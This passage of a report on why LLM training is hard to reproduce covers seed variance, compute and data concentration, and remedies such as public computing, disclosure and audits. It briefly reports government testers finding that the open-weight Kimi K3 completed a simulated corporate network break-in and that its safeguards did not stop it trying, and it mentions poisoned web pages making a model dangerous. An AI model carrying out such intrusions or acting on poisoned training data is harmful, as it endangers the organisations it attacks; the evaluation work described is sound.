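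Outsiders found a mistake in one leading laboratory's analysis and explained a mistake in another's without rebuilding GPT-3 or Chinchilla. They could do this because both laboratories had published their methods in detail. If OpenAI had been as secretive in 2020 as it became with GPT-4, Porian and colleagues would have had no set-up to copy.

### The problem of a single run

Even a full-size comparison can mislead if it includes only one training run on each side. A number called the random seed sets the model's initial weights and the order of its training data, so changing the seed produces a different model even if nothing else changes. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish the artifact, one particular trained model, from the procedure that produced it. Testing an artifact may reveal little about the procedure, which is what McGraw's questions are about.

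Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, changing only the random seed. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's AI chips. On most tasks the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 copies, but it scored higher than all of them on a test of matching duplicate questions and lower than all of them on a reading test. Differences in the training set-up may explain part of that gap. Sellam and colleagues recommend averaging results over seeds and calculating the uncertainty from the choice of both seeds and test questions.

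Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did the same for models that, like today's LLMs, predict the next token. They added nine new seeds to the existing run at each of five sizes of Pythia, an open model family, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, making 50 runs in all. Average accuracy hardly depended on the seed, except in two of the ten runs at the largest size, both of which had loss spikes.

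Individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found that it was about 0.5 by the end of training. On a four-choice test where chance alone would produce 25% agreement, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to about 62% of the questions, even though they could earn the same score.

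It is uncertain whether this holds for large models. Stronger models answer more questions correctly, so their answers probably agree more often. But the only unstable runs occurred at the largest size, and loss spikes also interrupted the training of the 65-billion-parameter K2, so size alone does not prevent instability. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of the cost. They mention another group that trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each but did not release the intermediate copies it analysed. Training those ten models would cost about $140,000 in total at the prices used above.

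Suppose a researcher trains one model on raw data and another on cleaned data, and scores vary between random seeds with a standard deviation of one point. Chance alone would produce a gap of 2.8 points or more about one time in twenty. McGraw's two-model experiment could therefore detect a large effect of cleaning the data, but detecting a modest one would take several runs of each version. A company that trains its leading model once has the same difficulty, and may not know which of the model's behaviors came from the training recipe and which from chance.

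### Cheap models that nobody can rerun

BERT also shows that lack of access to the training data is a separate obstacle from cost. Training a copy took about 1,728 chip-hours, a trivial amount for Google, yet Sellam and colleagues, who worked there, could not reproduce the original exactly because its dataset was no longer available. They used a later version collected in the same way. DeepSeek-V3 has the same problem on a larger scale. Many organisations could afford its final training run, but without the training data, which DeepSeek has not released, they can only build something similar.

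Fully open projects remove this obstacle. Olmo 3 and K2 come with their data, code and training records. Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, has released models of 8 billion and 32 billion parameters and publishes its experiments as they run, including the failures. Swiss public institutions released Apertus, the largest of the group, in 2025 with the code for reconstructing its training data. Training its 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or $10 million at the same prices as before. That is about a sixteenth of 10^26 FLOP, which the largest closed models exceed.

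Researchers who use a language model as an instrument have good reason to accept that gap. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) advises social scientists to start with small, open models, because being able to repeat a finding matters more than a high benchmark score. The paper also describes failures that neither cost nor secrecy explains. One team re-examined seven papers that reported better reasoning after a form of extra training, and found that the papers had understated how well the models performed beforehand. BIML complained about the same careless treatment of baselines in 2020, and the team did not need a new frontier model to check for it.

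### One collider, two detectors

Several independent groups could examine one expensive language model without anyone building a second, much as particle physicists check each other's results from a collider that nobody can afford to duplicate. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva serves two large general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, which separate teams designed and run. In July 2012, both teams announced that they had found a new particle, the Higgs boson, and each result was a check on the other.

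The collider analogy works for claims about what a model does, but not for claims about why training made it do so. Every collision is a new event and the two detectors record different ones, whereas two laboratories that test the same model are examining the outcome of a single training run, with whatever accidents its seed and data introduced. A cluster of chips is more like the collider than a model is, since it can run many experiments, but each frontier run occupies it for weeks or months. The physicists also built their own detectors at a publicly funded laboratory, while the vendor of a closed model decides who may examine it, with what tools and for how long.

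## Compute concentration and the proposed remedies

A few private companies own most of the chips that train language models, and many critics trace the problem BIML describes to this concentration of computing power. "Concentration" can mean that few companies own the chips, that few can train a frontier model, or that few sell access to finished models. Each meaning needs its own figures, because a company can train a leading model on rented chips or sell access to a model it did not build.

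### Owners, trainers and sellers

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate relies on company disclosures and outside analysts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that it leaves out chips smuggled into China.

The largest owners of compute are still buying more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists planned capital spending for 2026 of about $220 billion at Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion at Meta. The total is more than $700 billion, though not all of it pays for AI chips. The spending strains even these companies. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

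OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power five leading developers were using for research, training and serving customers in December 2025. The unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | Computing power in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
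|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

These five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A newcomer with enough money could therefore rent chips, but the price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in early 2026, and the leaders' computing power is growing faster than the world's supply. If OpenAI and Anthropic held 20% of the world's computing power and quadrupled it every year while the total tripled, they would hold 40% within two and a half years and about 80% within five. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, since chip makers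 may be unable to keep up.

The market for access to finished models is harder to describe. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal sellers score 1,000. US agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates a concentration index of about 1,150 for July 2026 from usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Its users probably switch models more readily than most customers do. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the index for the model market at 2,086 in early 2026, down from 4,558 three years earlier, as OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%.

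Other groups of customers depend more heavily on one seller. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* describes a survey by Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, of 100 executives at large companies. The executives expected OpenAI to take 53% of their model spending in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18% each. Those shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 3,460.

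BIML's argument depends mainly on who can train a model. Competition among sellers may lower prices and give customers a choice, but it does not enable customers to rebuild a closed model.

### How far universities have fallen behind

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) analyzed 171,394 conference papers and found that large technology firms and elite universities had gained ground in AI research since 2012. It attributed the gap between large firms and other universities to computing power and called this gap the "compute divide".

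*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and counted a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter for models of its time. Academic laboratories built about 65% of large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one.

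Industry's share of notable models has kept growing. Companies produced over 90% of them in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, size or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models.

Most academics work on a much smaller scale. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Four H100s at 40% utilisation would take about 17 years to train Llama 2 70B. In a few days, the same GPUs could complete one of the small experiments that explained the scaling-law dispute.

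Universities still do most of the published research on foundation models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 and attributed 4,851 to academic institutions and 1,425 to companies. The median accepted paper used four GPUs. Only 13.3% of the papers concerned pre-training, the large initial stage of training, so academics mostly study models somebody else built.

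The same survey supports BIML's older complaint about careless reporting. Only about one paper in six gave the number of GPUs used. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the published number with what the first author told them, and in 46% of these cases the author had used more GPUs than the paper reported. Such underreporting makes the work look cheaper to repeat than it is.

### Three views of concentration

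#### It harms science and competition

Besiroglu and colleagues argue that powerful models will receive less scrutiny as universities lose the means to build them. Academics can criticise a company's methods without risking its profits or their own jobs, and they have more reason to publish bad news. The paper mentions a Google researcher who reportedly lost her job over an article on the dangers of large language models. In a sample of 94 papers that introduced new models, all-academic teams released their code 81% of the time, and the fitted trend implies about 49% for all-industry teams.

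This is good evidence of a difference in openness, but it does not measure how many errors go unnoticed as a result. Companies also have reasons to find faults in the products they sell, and they can watch millions of people use those products. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that the incentive is strong enough, because customers cannot easily judge the risks and companies profit from being first to market.

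The concern about competition is that a chip owner could refuse to supply its competitors. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic while developing competing models. So far, the owners have chosen to earn rent from competitors rather than refuse them. Google also supplies OpenAI, and SpaceX's AI division agreed to rent Anthropic all of one data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year.

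#### It follows from scale, and rivals wear it down

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so large firms can spread the expense over more customers. On this view, one should expect few developers, and competition still limits their power. In *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, Martens (2025) argues that distillation, or training on another model's answers, keeps eroding the leaders' advantage.

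His view has proved partly right. OpenAI's market share has fallen, and open-weight models trail the closed leaders by only a few months. But frontier models have become more expensive to build since he wrote, and a developer that learns from a leading model still needs someone else to build that model first. This kind of competition lowers prices but doesn't give anyone an independent way to check the original model.

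#### It makes oversight easier

The third view comes from researchers who worry about dangerous uses of AI. Akimitsu summarises Sastry and colleagues' case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024): computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is extremely concentrated. Governments can find a large data centre, deny chips to a buyer, and count the chips a developer has. They cannot do the same with algorithms, which people can copy for free. The concentrated supply chain also means that governments have very few companies to regulate. By Akimitsu's figures, one firm sells about 86% of AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced ones.

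Events in June 2026 showed how much control a government can have when few companies build the best models. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide. International access to the more widely used model resumed on 1 July.

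Open-weight models limit that control. British and American government testers examined whether Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, could break into a simulated company network. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Concentration may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by months without preventing it. Withdrawing a model also hinders verification, because researchers abroad could not test Anthropic's models while they were unavailable.

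#### Where BIML stands

BIML shares the first group's concern about scrutiny, although its main interest is security rather than academic careers or prices. Its call to regulate the makers of foundation models also depends on there being few of them, which is the third group's point. But it disagrees with that group about openness. McGraw and colleagues welcome open-weight models such as Llama and praise the OLMo project for also releasing its data and tools, while someone who mainly fears misuse would see these releases as a loss of control. BIML also recommends smaller, specialised models for many users, which is similar to Martens's recommendation that Europe build small models on top of large ones.

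### Data feudalism and its critics

Money for chips would not be enough to rebuild a model if the training data were unavailable. McGraw and colleagues call this second barrier "data feudalism", with the companies that control the data as lords and the users who produce it as serfs. In their account, the first AI developers could freely collect data from the early internet, but platforms and publishers have since learned what their text is worth and have begun to restrict access to it. A company that scraped the internet early, or runs a large platform, therefore has a "data moat", an advantage that competitors cannot easily match.

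Late arrivals also face recursive pollution, the contamination of training data by model output, which is the top risk on BIML's 2024 list. McGraw and colleagues argue that only collections made by 2021 are free of text from language models. A newcomer cannot now scrape the internet as it was then, so some of the leaders' advantage may be impossible to buy.

In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, Alden Abbott and Satya Marar of the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, dispute that data keeps competitors out. They point to open datasets and to brokers and publishers who license text to firms of any size. They add that developers can generate artificial data, and that having the right data for a task often matters more than having a lot of it. Their best evidence is that seventeen laboratories had produced models better than GPT-4 by November 2024.

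Their definition of a barrier is also narrow, because an entry cost counts only if it leaves consumers worse off than a government remedy would. By that standard, a dataset could cost a billion dollars without being a barrier. Their own figures also show that new models do not automatically win customers. ChatGPT still had 61.3% of chatbot use in December 2025, and Microsoft's Copilot, also built on OpenAI's models, had another 12.6%.

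Abbott and Marar have the better evidence on whether new firms can enter the market. DeepSeek and Moonshot built strong models without owning Google's search records or Meta's social networks. But while a competitor needs only data that are good enough, a researcher who wants to rerun a model needs the data it was trained on. If a poisoned batch of web pages made a model dangerous, a researcher who trains on different data will not discover this. Data feudalism therefore does little to explain why there are so few leading developers, but it is a strong explanation for why their work is hard to check.

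### What the remedies would restore

The proposed remedies differ in whether they help outsiders test what a model does, examine how it computes its answers, or find out why training made it that way.

#### Public computing

The United States, Britain and the European Union all have programmes to give researchers computing power. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot and supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million, roughly what the four companies in Fitzgerald's list spend in 25 minutes, for a permanent operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center.

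Allen and Taufer warn that public machines may not reach the researchers who most need them. The most research-intensive American universities accounted for about three-quarters of the computing time on national academic systems between 2014 and 2023.

Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol and part of Britain's AI Research Resource, shows what such a machine could do. It has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100, which performs at most 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation the whole machine manages about 2.1 × 10^18 operations a second. Dividing a run's compute by that speed gives the time it would take:

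| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | One run | Two runs, for a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 4.6 days | 9 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 18 days | 36 days |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 34 days | 68 days |
| A run of 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 | 18 months | 3 years |
| A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 | 7.4 years | 15 years |

McGraw's experiment with raw and cleaned data is feasible on a public machine for a model like DeepSeek-V3, provided other users give up the machine for five weeks. Training each version three times, to account for random variation between runs, would take three and a half months. The experiment is impractical on this machine for a frontier model, because a single run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take seven years and the model would be long out of date by then. A site with 100,000 such chips could finish that run in about five months.

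How researchers use their chips matters as much as how many they have. The EU announced a €200 billion AI investment initiative in February 2025, and Martens advises European policymakers to support small models built on top of large ones because training large models is risky. That may be sound industrial policy, but it would not help anyone test a vendor's training decisions, because a fine-tuned model inherits them. Besiroglu and colleagues would instead prioritize work that companies are likely to neglect, including research on how large models work and fail.

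#### Disclosure duties

The EU's AI Act requires the closest thing to the ingredients label that McGraw wants. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU have had to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the European Commission's template, the summary lists the main datasets and the largest websites the developer scraped.

A hospital could use a summary of the training data to check whether a model's medical material came from journals or web forums, and researchers could look for sources with known problems. But the summary does not contain the data itself, so they could not search for one person's records or a planted document, or rerun the training.

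Publishing methods and experimental results would make more checks possible again at little cost, as the scaling-law dispute showed. The public data summary that the EU requires does not cover methods or experimental results, and the leading companies now disclose less about their methods than they did in 2020.

#### Outside audits

An auditor could examine a closed model without the developer releasing it to everyone. Besiroglu and colleagues propose independent audits and "structured access", in which a developer lets approved researchers study a model under agreed limits. OpenAI and Meta ran early programmes of this kind for GPT-3 and OPT-175B. If auditors had access to the weights of a fixed version of a model, they could measure its error rates and trace the computations behind an answer.

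Audits could also restore some checks on training itself, if auditors were allowed to read the developer's records. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 research computing went into final runs, which implies that the company runs many experiments. Some of them probably compare datasets or training methods, as McGraw wants. An auditor could review those results for a tiny fraction of the price of a new training run, and could ask for a further experiment where the records were inconclusive.

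The difficulty is keeping the auditor independent. A favourable report is weak evidence if the developer pays the auditor, chooses which experiments to show and can end the arrangement. Besiroglu and colleagues leave the questions of funding and trade secrets to a future task force.

#### Government access before release

A June 2026 US executive order created a process for the government to review frontier models before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a voluntary framework that gives officials access up to 30 days in advance, but argues that it works like a licensing system in practice.

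Thirty days is long enough to test for many dangerous abilities but too short to retrain a frontier model. Government testers may know about threats that outside researchers do not, but early access to a finished model does not reveal how its training data shaped it. The public also learns little from the reviews. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release details about the framework.

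Government testers can publish their results. British and American testers published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot announced the model, including the model's scores and the limits of the comparison. Similar reports on closed models would let customers check a vendor's claims about a model's behaviour against independent measurements.
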